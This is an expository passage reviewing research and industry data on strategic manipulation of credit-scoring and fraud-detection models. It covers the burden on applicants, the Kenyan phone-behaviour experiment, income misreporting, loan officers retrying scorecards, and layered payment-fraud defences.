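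Publishing the scoring rule can help when the changes it rewards are improvements. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (2020) argues that decision-makers may do better by telling people what counts. In the paper's method, the decision-maker tries different rules and observes how outcomes change, so its decisions are worse while it learns. The theory covers only linear models, and the method suits short loans better than long ones because the lender must wait for each loan's outcome.

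### The burden on honest applicants

Moving the thresholds to 43 and 51 also affects people who would have repaid anyway. Take three of them, with these incomes and utilisations:

- 50 and 30: still approved at no cost
- 40 and 45: must add 3 thousand of income, at a cost of 9
- 41 and 56: would need to spend 12, so stays refused

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average cost that people who deserve approval would have to incur to get it, whether or not they do. Here it rises from 0 to (0 + 9 + 12)/3 = 7.

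Milli and colleagues prove that, under a certain assumption about costs, the trade-off between accuracy and social burden is unavoidable. Compared with the best rule for applicants who never respond, any rule that is more accurate after applicants respond also has a higher social burden. The most accurate rule has the highest burden of any worth considering. They suggest that institutions choose a rule between these two, or raise the cutoff gradually as applicants learn.

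The assumption is that the effort a change takes depends only on the probability of repayment before and after it. Moving to a higher probability takes more effort the larger the increase, and moving to a lower one takes none. This roughly describes someone who has to earn more or repay debt. It describes misstatement poorly, since typing a false income takes the same effort whatever the figure.

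The burden can also fall unequally. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 US credit scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Lenders typically required a score of 58 for a prime-rate loan. Black borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff widened the gap in burden between the two groups. If two groups have the same scores but one pays 1.5 times as much for every change, its burden is 1.5 times as large, and the gap grows with the cutoff. The scores are real, but the researchers assumed the cost per point rather than measuring what borrowers spent.

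### Applicants who respond imperfectly

If applicants responded perfectly to the scoring rule, their scores would cluster at the cutoff, with none just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for this pattern in US credit scores from 2003, when many lenders used a cutoff of 620 for prime-rate loans, and found a smooth distribution. This evidence is only suggestive, because lenders also used other information and different cutoffs. Assuming that some people find it harder than others to raise their scores doesn't repair the theory, because that changes only who responds. The theory still predicts that nobody would make the effort and stop short of the cutoff, but people did in a field experiment in Kenya, described in the next section.

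Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy response model, in which each person responds perfectly to a slightly wrong idea of the rule. Take three applicants with an income of 45 and a utilisation of 66, each of whom values approval at 10:

- One believes the limit is 62, pays 4 to reach it, and is still refused.
- One believes it is 57, pays 9, and gets the loan with two points to spare.
- One believes it is 55, which would cost 11, and does nothing.

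Across many applicants, these errors smooth out the crowd and the empty band, so the cutoff swings less when the lender retrains. The lender's best cutoff is also lower, because fewer bad risks get through, and the social burden is lower too. Within a broad class of models in which nobody spends more than approval is worth, perfect response leads to the strictest cutoff and the highest burden. A lender that assumes applicants respond perfectly may therefore turn away good customers to stop manipulation that few people could carry out.

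### Hiding or randomising the rule

If applicants' errors protect the lender, it might keep the rule secret to cause more of them. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, tested this on decision trees. On card-fraud data, a hidden tree initially did at least as well as their alternative, but it lost that advantage once the simulated applicants had pooled about 100 outcomes, a number a broker could easily see. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) adds that hiding the current rule can cause more mistakes when people respond to past rules instead.

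Geary and Gouk's alternative is to publish two trees and pick one at random for each applicant. Suppose one tree requires an income of at least 40 and the other a utilisation of 59 or less. Satisfying only one tree gives a half chance of approval, which is worth 5 to an applicant who values approval at 10. An applicant with income 38 and utilisation 62 can satisfy the utilisation tree at a cost of 3, so they do that and get the loan half the time. For an applicant with income 37 and utilisation 66, satisfying the income tree would cost 9 and satisfying the utilisation tree would cost 7. Either change would be worthwhile if the lender used only that tree, but each costs more than 5, so this applicant does nothing.

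After people responded to the model, a pair of trees was more accurate than the best single tree by up to 0.13 on the card-fraud data and 0.08 on Give Me Some Credit, a public loan dataset. The gain depended on how hard features were assumed to be to change, and the pair had no advantage when changes were very easy or very hard. Geary and Gouk measured this difficulty as a squared distance over the features, with no separate treatment of fields that a borrower can't change. Two identical applicants can also get different decisions. Geary and Gouk acknowledge this as a fairness problem, and a lender would struggle to explain it to the applicant it refused.

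### Which results apply to tree ensembles

Hardt and colleagues' efficient method for learning a near-optimal rule requires separable costs, which have the form

c(x, x′) = max(0, c₂(x′) − c₁(x)).

If costs are separable, all applicants agree on which approved record is cheapest to reach, so the lender only has to decide how expensive that record should be. But *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) shows that separable costs make moving between any two records free in at least one direction. The costs in the small loan model break this condition even if worsening a record is free. Going from income 40 and utilisation 70 to income 35 and utilisation 50 costs 20, and going back costs 15.

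| Result | Rules covered | Assumption about costs |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient learning of a near-optimal rule (Hardt and colleagues) | Published rule is a cutoff on cost, whatever the true pattern | Separable |
| Finding a near-optimal rule is NP-hard (Hardt and colleagues) | Any | General distances |
| Raising the cutoff cancels all responses | Linear only | Straight-line distance |
| Some approval regions are impossible (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld) | Any, including ensembles | Mainly straight-line distance |
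| More accuracy means more burden (Milli and colleagues) | Any, including ensembles | Depend only on repayment probability |
| Retraining swings, and perfect response maximises burden (Jagadeesan and colleagues) | A cutoff on one feature | Rise with distance |
| The best random mixture is never worse than the best single rule (Geary and Gouk) | Any, but tested on single trees | Known and the same for everyone |

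The theorems that cover ensembles describe limits and trade-offs but don't provide a practical way to train one. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) offers a training method for non-linear models, but the method uses the gradient of the score, so it doesn't work on trees. To predict how applicants will respond to an ensemble, a lender must run the MILP or a faster search for each applicant, and do so again whenever the model changes. GROOT, the robust training method that can restrict feature changes to defaulters, is probably the closest practical substitute, although it limits the size of the changes instead of weighing their cost against their benefit.

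### Why a lender might collect less data

The value of approval has been fixed so far, but it can depend on how much the lender knows. *Data Regulation in Credit Markets* (Rajan and Xiong, 2024) models a lender that can look up a borrower's digital profile, which can include the type of phone they use or the time of day they apply. In the paper's numerical example, half the borrowers are good and repay with probability 0.95, and the other half are bad and repay with probability 0.80. A bad borrower can pay to make their profile look good.

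If nobody fakes a profile, the lender's best interest rate is 22.6% for a good profile and 32.5% for a bad one. It charges 27.1% when it has no profile. The lower rate for a good profile gives bad borrowers a reason to fake one. If half of them succeed, a borrower with a good profile has only a two-thirds chance of being good, and the rate for that profile rises to 25.6%. If all of them succeed, the lender can't use the profile to distinguish good borrowers from bad, and the rate rises to 27.1%, the same as with no profile.

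The more often the lender looks at profiles, the more a fake profile is worth, so bad borrowers fake more. A lender can therefore earn more by looking less often, even when the data are free. In the example, its profit is highest when it sees about 70% of profiles, while borrowers as a group do best at about 16%. The result depends on faking being cheap; if faking costs 40% more, the lender does best by looking at every profile.

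Borrowers must also be able to see that the lender is limiting how many profiles it looks at. If they can't, a lender that promises restraint has an incentive to look at more, and borrowers expect this. Rajan and Xiong conclude that disclosure rules can raise a lender's profit by making its promise believable. Their theory is about easily faked data and a lender with no competitors, and it doesn't address the choice between trees and other models. It gives no reason to discard bureau records that are hard to fake.

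Evidence from privacy laws supports only part of the argument. Rajan and Xiong also predict that borrowers who share their data can get better terms when others may withhold theirs. *Privacy Regulation and Fintech Lending* reports that online lenders' interest rates and default rates fell relative to those of other lenders after California gave consumers more control over their data. But these lenders also made greater use of non-traditional scoring models, which doesn't suggest restraint. A 2026 study by Agarwal and colleagues, summarised by UCLA Anderson Review, found that removing personal data from lending in India reduced access to loans for borrowers with no credit history or assets.

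## What applicants and loan officers have been seen to do

Theories of strategic response use assumed costs for changing the data a model sees, such as 3 for each extra thousand of income. Few researchers have measured the actual costs. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, did so in Kenya by paying people to change how they used their phones. Others have searched lending records for signs of manipulation, such as too many incomes just below a cutoff.

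### Paying people to use their phones differently

Digital credit apps lend small sums based on a score computed from phone data, such as how often the owner makes calls. Around the time of the experiment, about 27% of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they built an app that collected the same kind of data and paid out cash instead. In Nairobi, 1,557 smartphone owners installed it, and it recorded more than 1,000 measures of how they used their phones.

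The app gave participants three kinds of weekly challenge:

- In a control week, they received the same payment however they used the phone.
- In a simple challenge, they earned money for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call.
- In a complex challenge, they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. A linear formula with at most three behaviours set the payment.

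In the control weeks, the researchers recorded how each person naturally behaved. In the simple challenges, they chose the behaviour and the payment at random, so they could measure how far people would change a behaviour for a given payment.

To turn these responses into costs, Björkegren and colleagues assume that changing a behaviour from its natural level x₀ to x costs

½c(x − x₀)²,

where c is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Under this quadratic formula, each additional call costs more than the one before. If a rule pays β per call, people keep adding calls until the next one would cost as much as it earns, which happens at x = x₀ + β/c. The table applies this to a reward of half a cent per action.

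| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents per action squared) | Extra actions per week |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | 0.035 | 14.3 |
| Text received | 0.037 | 13.5 |
| Call made | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Call received | 1.11 | 0.5 |

The order is plausible, since texts are cheaper than calls and it is easier to call someone than to get them to call. The individual estimates are rough. In a separate regression, each extra cent of reward raised the number of texts sent by an estimated 24.5, with a standard error of 16.1.

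People also differed in how easily they could change their behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. Someone at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th, when differences that the survey didn't explain are included.

### A formula that allows for manipulation

Ordinary training chooses an intercept α and a weight β to minimise the average of

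(y − α − βx₀)²,

where y is the payment the researchers would make if they knew the person's true income. The strategy-robust estimator replaces natural behaviour with the behaviour that the rule itself will cause:

(y − α − β(x₀ + β/cᵢ))²

cᵢ is person i's cost. If everyone had the same cost c, everyone's payment would rise by β²/c, and the researchers could cancel the rise by lowering α. For the same reason, a lender with a linear rule can sometimes undo all responses by raising its cutoff.

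The harm arises because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others. If the rule pays half a cent per text, a typical person sends 14 more texts and earns about 7 cents more. Someone who finds texting twice as easy sends 29 more and earns about 14 cents more, so the formula counts a difference in ease of texting as a difference in income. Halving the weight, β, shrinks the 7-cent gap between them to less than 2 cents, because the gap depends on β². The estimator therefore tends to reduce the weights on easily changed behaviours, though it may raise them if the people who manipulate most easily are also those the decision-maker wants to reward.

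To predict income, the ordinary method (LASSO, a linear regression that drops weak predictors) added 0.625 cents for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each text sent. The robust formula lowered the amount for each call slightly, to 0.542, and cut the penalty for each text sent to 0.107. It dropped texts received and instead subtracted 0.121 for each evening text, which people found somewhat harder to change.

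### The cost of disclosing the rule

In the complex challenges, the researchers randomly decided who faced which formula and who could see it. Those who could see it also had a calculator that showed what they would earn for any number of calls or texts. The table gives the typical error in the payment (root mean squared error, in dollars), averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

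| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Natural behaviour in control weeks | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Secret rule, observed | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed rule, predicted from the cost estimates | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Disclosed rule, observed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3% higher than the secret ordinary rule's, with a standard error of 4.2 percentage points. An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reported about 8% for the same comparison. The robust rule performed about 11% worse when disclosed than when secret.

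Across all the characteristics, the disclosed robust rule had 11% lower error than the disclosed ordinary rule, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The cost estimates predicted that disclosure would more than double the ordinary rule's error, but it rose by only 23%. People responded less, or less skilfully, than the theory of perfect response implies, as Jagadeesan and colleagues would expect.

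Keeping the formula secret was effective in the short run. When participants knew only which characteristic the app was predicting, 61% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction that the formula penalised. When the formula was disclosed, 75% went in the rewarded direction, although few of the individual changes were statistically significant. But participants had little chance to learn a secret rule, because each challenge lasted under a week and nobody received a secret challenge after seeing the formula for the same characteristic. Borrowers who use a lending app for years and discuss it with friends have many more chances to learn its rules.

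Most lenders can't run an experiment like this one and might instead ask experts to estimate the costs. Feedzai's card-payment study and the cost-aware training method both relied on expert judgement. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including researchers and staff of the Nairobi research centre, to predict how Kenyans would respond to each payment. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

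Rough cost estimates may still be better than none. In the study's 2026 online appendix, the researchers used their model of behaviour to predict the error of disclosed income rules. The predicted error was $3.88 for an ordinary rule, $3.64 for one trained on the survey costs, and $3.59 for one trained on the measured costs. Training on the survey costs gave no improvement for rules that predict intelligence.

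The experiment differs from lending in several ways. The phone data explained under 3% of the variation in income, so manipulation could not reduce accuracy much. Participants kept the money, while a borrower has to repay it. Payment also rose smoothly with each rewarded action, so even a small change earned something, whereas an applicant who faces a cutoff gets nothing for a change that falls short.

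### Incomes just below a cutoff in Canada

When a published rule depends on one reported number, manipulation can show up as a cluster of people on the favourable side of the cutoff. Mikhed, Raina and colleagues (2024), in *Debtor income manipulation in consumer credit contracts*, found such a cluster when they studied 478,053 consumer proposals filed by insolvent Canadians between 2006 and 2019. In a consumer proposal, a debtor agrees to repay part of what they owe over up to five years, and creditors forgive the rest.

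The amount a bankrupt person pays creditors depends on surplus income, which is monthly income minus certain expenses and an allowance for family size. Before September 2009, a bankrupt person with a surplus income of $200 or more paid half of it to creditors for 9 months. A reform raised this to 21 months but left the rule below $200 unchanged. Reporting $199 instead of $200 therefore reduced the total payment from about $2,100 to about $900. The rules formally apply only to bankruptcy, but creditors usually reject a proposal that offers less than they would get in bankruptcy, so the jump affects proposals too.

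To estimate how many debtors moved below the cutoff, Mikhed and colleagues sorted the filings into $100 bands of surplus income. They fitted a smooth curve to the bands outside the range from −$100 to $200, then compared the curve with the number of filings inside that range. After the reform, there were 4,354 more filings in the range than the curve predicted, or 7.9%. Narrower bands or a simpler curve gave estimates between 12% and 18%. Before the reform, the number of filings did not drop at $200, so a general preference for incomes under $200 can't explain the excess.

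Some of the debtors who moved below the cutoff did not start just above it. Mikhed and colleagues argue that the cost of misreporting is mainly fixed, so someone whose true surplus income is $600 can report $190 about as easily as someone at $210 can. The quadratic costs from Kenya would describe this behaviour poorly, because they suit changes that take effort each time, such as making another call.

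The misreporting here makes people look poorer and is linked to fewer defaults, whereas a lender would expect inflated income to be linked to more. After the reform, filers with a surplus income between $0 and $200 became 7% less likely to default, relative to filers with surplus incomes from −$400 to −$100. The natural explanation is that some of them had hidden income to fall back on. The evidence is modest, since the estimate is only just significant at the 5% level. Most people in this group reported honestly, so the manipulators must have defaulted much less often to produce this drop. If they made up 12% of the group, they would have to default less than half as often as the others to lower the average by 7%.

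Mikhed and colleagues estimate that creditors lost between 12% and 36% of their total repayment on each manipulated filing. Creditors did not generally reject more of the filings just below the cutoff, but they did reject more from debtors with valuable assets or high home equity, whose low income looked inconsistent with the rest of the form.

Every filing also goes through a trustee, usually an accountant, who has a legal duty to ensure that it is accurate. This probably limited manipulation, but some debtors seem to have sought out lenient trustees. An earlier version of the study, *Debtor Fraud in Consumer Debt Renegotiation* (2022), reports that manipulators travelled farther to reach them.

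### Overstated assets and income

Loan applicants usually want to look richer. In *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, Garmaise (2015) found that significantly more US mortgage borrowers reported assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them. Those just above were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on their payments, in a sample where 20% of borrowers did so overall. The difference was more than 40 points when the lender had not verified the assets. If everyone reported honestly, the two groups should be about equal in size and risk.

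A few thousand dollars of missing savings can hardly cause that much extra delinquency. People who round their assets up past a threshold probably also differ from other borrowers, for example by having less reliable incomes or misstating other fields. So even a small misstatement may be a warning about the whole application.

Ambrose, Conklin and Yoshida studied stated income in *Credit Rationing, Income Exaggeration, and Adverse Selection in the Mortgage Market*, using records from New Century, a subprime lender. Before the 2008 financial crisis, US borrowers could often choose a "low-doc" mortgage, which required little proof of income. These loans defaulted more often than fully documented ones. Ambrose and colleagues trace most of the additional risk to borrowers who could have verified their income but chose not to, rather than to those who have trouble documenting it, such as the self-employed.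 The borrowers who chose not to verify their income were also more likely to have exaggerated it.

A lender that lets applicants choose whether to prove their income should treat that choice as information. A model trained only on the income figure would score a documented income of 50,000 the same as an undocumented one.

Evidence from online lending is more limited. *Income Rounding and Loan Performance in the Peer-to-Peer Market* studies borrowers who report round-number incomes, which anyone can check in the public Lending Club data. Rounding alone is weak evidence of lying, because many honest people who earn 49,600 will type 50,000. Garmaise's comparison is more convincing because honest rounding should move roughly as many people down to a threshold as up to it, while he found that those above it were also much worse borrowers.

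Some borrowers improve their bureau record instead, through the piggybacking deals described earlier. In the United States, a cardholder can add another person to an account as an authorised user, and the account's history can appear in that person's credit file. Parents do this for their children, and some companies sell places on strangers' accounts. *Credit Where None Is Due?* (2013), by the Federal Reserve economists Brevoort, Avery and Canner, found that people with short or thin credit histories could gain the most in credit score. Kireev and colleagues assumed that every such deal closes half the gap to the maximum score, which would overstate the gain for someone with a long record of missed payments.

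### Loan officers who tried again

The closest match to the black-box searches in the research literature comes from loan officers at a bank. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied 242,011 applications for consumer loans made at a major European bank between May 2008 and June 2010. A loan officer entered the customer's details, and a scorecard returned a rating from 1 (best) to 24. The system refused any loan with a rating worse than the cutoff. The officer could not overrule the refusal but could change the details and request a new rating.

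The bank paid officers a bonus of up to 25% of salary, based mainly on how much they lent and not on whether customers repaid. It later checked documents for a random sample of loans. Its official systems kept only the last attempt for each application, so officers generally didn't know that one risk-management database stored every attempt. It held 442,255 attempts, or 1.83 per application.

In one case from May 2009, when the rating had to be 11 or better, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the rating was 12. Raising the income to €1,950 and lowering the debts to €10,000 produced an 11. The officer then tried debts of €19,000, which failed, went back to €10,000, and made the loan. The debts can't have been both €19,000 and €10,000, so the final figure was not a correction. The officer's steps resemble a decision-based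 search such as HopSkipJump.

The same pattern appears across the whole bank. On 1 January 2009, the bank tightened its cutoff from 14 to 11 because of the financial crisis, without changing the scorecard or the officers' targets. The table shows the average number of attempts, grouped by the customer's first rating.

| Period | First rating just good enough | First rating one step too low |
|---|---|---|
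| 2008, cutoff 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| 2009 and 2010, cutoff 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

When the cutoff changed, the jump in attempts moved with it. Customers who started with a rating of 12 averaged 0.83 more attempts after the change than before, although the only thing that had changed about that rating was that the bank now refused it.

Officers changed the inputs they controlled. Among applications that failed on the first attempt, ratings improved by an average of 0.61 steps between the first and last attempts, compared with 0.02 among those that first passed. Almost all the improvement came from the part of the score that covers income, expenses, assets and debts. The parts based on the credit bureau, the customer's bank account and personal details such as age hardly changed. Researchers who simulate attacks divide features into mutable and immutable in much the same way.

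More attempts could also mean that officers were fixing honest mistakes. Berg and colleagues tested this by looking at which loans defaulted within a year. Among loans that ended exactly at the old cutoff, 12.2% of those with more than two attempts defaulted, compared with 7.1% of the others. At the new cutoff, the figures were 10.1% and 7.8%. Away from the cutoff, where officers had no need to move a loan past it, the number of attempts made no significant difference to the default rate.

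Part of this gap may have an innocent cause. Each rating covers a range of scores, and a customer whose corrected details only just reach an 11 is probably riskier than the average 11. But other results point towards manipulation. Defaults were higher when officers spent less time on each attempt, and when they had lowered the customer's recorded expenses or debts, which is easier than adding income because it requires no document. The first rating also predicted default, but the improvement from later attempts did not. If the new details had been more accurate, the improvement should have predicted fewer defaults.

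The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (2020), estimates that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Manipulation was widespread, and officers who were performing poorly did more of it towards the end of the year.

Customers can run such a search too, at greater expense. Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg story about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approval patterns for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

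### When the inputs keep their values but lose their meaning

A score can also become unreliable without anyone entering a false figure. In *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a controlled experiment in which a bank began paying some loan officers based on how much they lent. Those officers made 31% more loans, and the average loan was 15% larger. The recorded characteristics of the approved borrowers did not change, but the default rate rose by 24%.

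Before officers were paid by volume, they presumably turned away some applicants who looked fine on paper but worried them in person. After the change, they gave more weight to the recorded figures. A scoring model trained on the earlier loans would have learned how often people with a given record repay when a careful officer has also approved them. It would underestimate the risk of the new loans, even if every field were correct.

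Rajan, Seru and Vig reported a similar failure on a much larger scale in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015). As US lenders sold more of their subprime mortgages to investors, they had less reason to gather information that investors would never see. A default model fitted to loans from years when lenders sold few mortgages underpredicted defaults in years when they sold many. The errors were largest for borrowers about whom this unrecorded information was most valuable.

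Neither study's findings depend on the form of the scoring model. A boosted ensemble can fit the old data more closely than a scorecard, but it can't recover information that was never in the data. Robust training and verification don't help either, because they protect against changes to a record, and here the record stays the same.

### From scorecards to tree ensembles

None of these lending records comes from a lender known to use boosted trees. The European bank's scorecard added five partial scores and converted the sum into a probability of default with a logistic formula. The Canadian rule used a single number, and the Kenyan formulas were linear. BGL BNP Paribas used a random forest, but the study of it did not look for manipulation by real customers.

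The loan officers' method should transfer most directly to tree ensembles, because they didn't need to know how the scorecard worked. They changed a few fields, looked at the rating, and usually needed only two or three attempts. Small changes would more often have no effect on a tree ensemble, and a few might backfire, like the rise in income from 38 to 39 in the small loan model. Cutting the debts from €23,000 to €10,000 would probably cross many thresholds at once, and a certificate for changes of a few percent would not cover a change that large.

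Clusters of applicants at a single income, like the one in Canada, are harder to spot in an ensemble's data, so finding none does not show that applicants report income honestly. Counting attempts per application works better because it requires only a log and is done the same way for every kind of model.

The Kenyan estimator cannot be applied directly to tree ensembles, because it relies on people responding to a fixed weight on each behaviour, but the measured costs would still be useful. If a favourable decision is worth 50 cents to someone, they would spend at most 50 cents changing a behaviour. At a cost of ½c(x − x₀)², that allows a change of about 14 calls or 53 texts. A lender could enter these limits into a verifier or a robust training method such as GROOT, in place of a uniform budget. For people who find manipulation twice as easy, the limit for calls would be about 20.

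## Fraud systems in operation, and what firms and supervisors say

The loan officers at the European bank could request a new rating as often as they liked. Someone who tests a payment system with stolen cards gets fewer attempts, because the scoring model is only one of several defences.

### The path of one payment

Suppose a fraudster uses a stolen card number to order a $900 phone. Fixed rules first stop anything the processor never accepts, such as a card on a block list. Another rule limits how often a card or device can try. One or more models then score the payment, and the processor approves it if the score is low and refuses it if the score is high. If the score is in between, the processor may ask for extra proof of identity, such as a one-time passcode sent to the cardholder's phone, or pass the order to a member of staff. If the payment goes through, the cardholder may notice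 it weeks later and dispute it. The processor learns of the fraud only after the dispute, and then adds the payment to the training data labelled as fraud.

Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account, describes the payment firm's fraud system, Radar, which assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds. About one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. A million payments would therefore include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would block about 1,000 legitimate payments by mistake. If robust training doubled the false positives, Radar would block about 2,000 legitimate payments per million, twice the number of frauds.

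*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes how Facebook arranges similar defences against spam. The first layer looks for automated activity, the second for fake or hijacked accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than a normal user. Only the fourth layer, the one most researchers attack, examines the content of a post. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible. The same post can also get different responses at different times, because the final step may be to remove it, ban the user, ask for proof that the user is human, or wait.

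Limits on attempts are the main obstacle to the black-box searches described earlier. If a processor allows five attempts per card per day, a search that takes 1,000 queries would need 200 cards to finish in one day, or 200 days with one card. The table shows how each defence affects such a search, and whether it makes the model's own decisions harder to flip.

| Defence | Effect on a search for weak points | Effect on the model's robustness |
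|---|---|---|
| Limit on attempts | Allows only a few trials per card or device | None |
| Fixed rules | Make refusals harder to interpret, since a rule may be the cause | None, but a cap on amounts limits the loss |
| Extra identity check | Stops some payments that the model would let through, but also reveals that the score was borderline | None |
| Human review | Delays the answer and makes it less predictable | None |
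| Several models | Requires a change that works on all of them, if each can refuse | The combined decision may be harder to flip |
| Retraining | Moves the thresholds, so earlier findings go out of date | Can improve or worsen it |

A model with weak robustness can therefore operate safely behind good defences for years. The weakness matters when someone gets around them, for example an employee who copies the model and searches offline, with no limit on attempts, for changes that evade it. It also matters when a fraudster happens to find a change that works and shares it. A processor that relies on the outer defences should test them separately, because a certificate for the model doesn't cover them.

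### Card testing

Criminals with long lists of card numbers often don't know which still work. In card testing, also called enumeration, they try many numbers, expiry dates or security codes, usually with small payments, and keep the combinations that succeed. They query the payment system to find valid cards, not to learn a model's thresholds.

Stripe reports that fraud on its network has shifted from mainly stolen cards to a growing mix that includes rapid card testing. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) says that Visa blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks over six months, while losses from enumeration fell by 16% in the second half of 2025, compared with a year earlier. The fall in losses is the more useful figure, because a rise in blocked attacks could mean that criminals tried more often, that Visa got better at detecting them, or both.

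Fraud losses can occur long after criminals test a card. Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025) examined payment data recovered from two criminal marketplaces and linked 85% to 93% of the exposed accounts to enumeration at least 12 months earlier. An engineered feature such as the number of payments in the last 24 hours can detect the testing, but it shows nothing unusual when a criminal uses the card a year later.

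Stripe has since built a larger model trained on tens of billions of payments. According to Web Directions' *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, a summary of an interview with the firm's head of data and AI, the model raised detection of card testing from 59% to 97%. This improvement is hard to judge without the false positive rate.

### From copied cards to persuaded customers

Official statistics show fraud moving away from types that have become harder to commit. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers ten years of card fraud. It counts cases by card, so a victim defrauded on two cards counts twice.

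| Type of card fraud | Cases, 2016 | Cases, 2025 | Losses, 2016 | Losses, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote purchase with stolen details | 1,437,832 | 3,196,962 | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| Lost or stolen card | 231,164 | 449,189 | £96.3m | £109.8m |
| Stolen identity used to open or take over an account | 31,756 | 103,171 | £40.0m | £54.0m |
| Counterfeit card | 108,597 | 18,477 | £36.9m | £4.7m |

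A counterfeit card carries data copied from another card's magnetic stripe. UK Finance attributes the long fall in counterfeit card fraud since 2008 to chip cards, which are much harder to copy. Criminals now use most counterfeits in countries that haven't fully adopted chips. An online buyer needs only the card's details, and such remote purchases made up 71% of card fraud losses in 2025.

European law introduced strong customer authentication, which requires two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code on the customer's phone. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* has data up to the end of 2024. Card fraud as a share of payment value was about 17 times as high when the other party was outside the European Economic Area as it was for domestic payments. Strong authentication may not be compulsory outside the area, which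 probably explains part of the difference. But cross-border payments differ in other ways too, so the ratio doesn't measure the effect of authentication alone.

UK Finance reports that criminals also get past the check by tricking customers into revealing one-time passcodes, which they use to add the card to a digital wallet or approve a purchase. In other cases they persuade the customer to send the money. This kind of manipulation accounted for 65% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in Europe in 2023 and 74% in 2024.

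British scams shifted in a similar way after banks began to check whether the name on an account matched the person the customer meant to pay. Scams that divert a payment to the wrong account fell from over half of losses from authorised payments in 2020 to just under a quarter in 2025. Losses from scams in which the customer pays the intended person, who turns out to be a fraudster, rose by 35% in one year.

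Making the model more robust would make little difference to these scams. The real customer makes the payment from their own phone, so no one has altered the features that describe the device or location. A model can still flag a new recipient or an unusual amount, but UK Finance warns that investment scams often begin with small payments that look normal.

### Invented people and forged documents

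In the foreword to the UK Finance report, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud-detection technology, write that criminals use synthetic identities, deepfakes and "selfie injections" to pass identity checks when opening accounts. A synthetic identity mixes real and invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. A selfie injection feeds a false image into the check in place of a live picture from the camera. The foreword gives no count of any of the three methods.

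The available figures show different trends. TransUnion's *The Impersonation Epidemic Drives Costly Fraud Attacks* (2026) reports that fraud in account creation accelerated in 2025, although the overall rate of suspected digital fraud fell to 3.8%. UK Finance's count of card accounts opened in someone else's name fell by 13%, to 21,141. TransUnion, a credit bureau that sells identity checks, measures suspected fraud, while UK Finance counts confirmed losses.

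UK Finance's category may also miss many synthetic identities. A real person whose name is used to borrow eventually complains, but an invented borrower has no one to complain, so the lender may record the unpaid loan as an ordinary default. A scoring model trained on these records will then score similar applicants as bad risks. That may be useful, but it doesn't show the lender that its identity checks failed.

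### Adaptation and ordinary drift

The data that a model receives can change because fraudsters adapt to the model or another defence, or because of ordinary drift that would have happened anyway, such as changes in how customers shop. Both can make an old model less accurate. Retraining on recent data is usually enough to deal with drift, but adaptive fraudsters may react to the new model as well.

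The rise in mobile banking fraud looks mostly like drift. Cases rose 21% in 2025 to just over 25,000, the highest on record, and UK Finance says this tracks the growth in people using mobile banking.

The fall in the average value of a remote-purchase fraud, from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, is harder to classify. UK Finance attributes it to authentication, which criminals can still get past, but with a smaller loss per case. The consumer organisation Which? suggests that fraudsters may choose small amounts to avoid banks' defences. The EBA and ECB think that small frauds may exploit exemptions from authentication. Customers may also be making smaller purchases online, which would be drift. Even fraudsters who choose small amounts on purpose may be reacting to the authentication rules rather than to a model.

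Loss figures rarely settle such questions because they include only successful frauds, so they can stay the same while attackers' behaviour changes. For example, 1,000 attempts with a 30% success rate produce 300 cases, and so do 600 attempts with a 50% success rate after fraudsters learn to make better ones. UK Finance leaves failed attempts out of its case counts.

It does estimate that banks prevented £1.68 billion of unauthorised fraud in 2025. Combined with the losses, this implies that criminals attempted about 6% more unauthorised fraud by value than in 2024, and that banks stopped about 70% of it, up from 67%. These figures don't show whether criminals changed their methods in response to a model.

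Some victims of investment and romance scams realise what happened only years later, so the 2025 total includes some fraud that took place in earlier years, when earlier models were in use. Definitions also change, and the EBA and ECB warn against comparing figures across editions of their report, because banks correct and reclassify their data.

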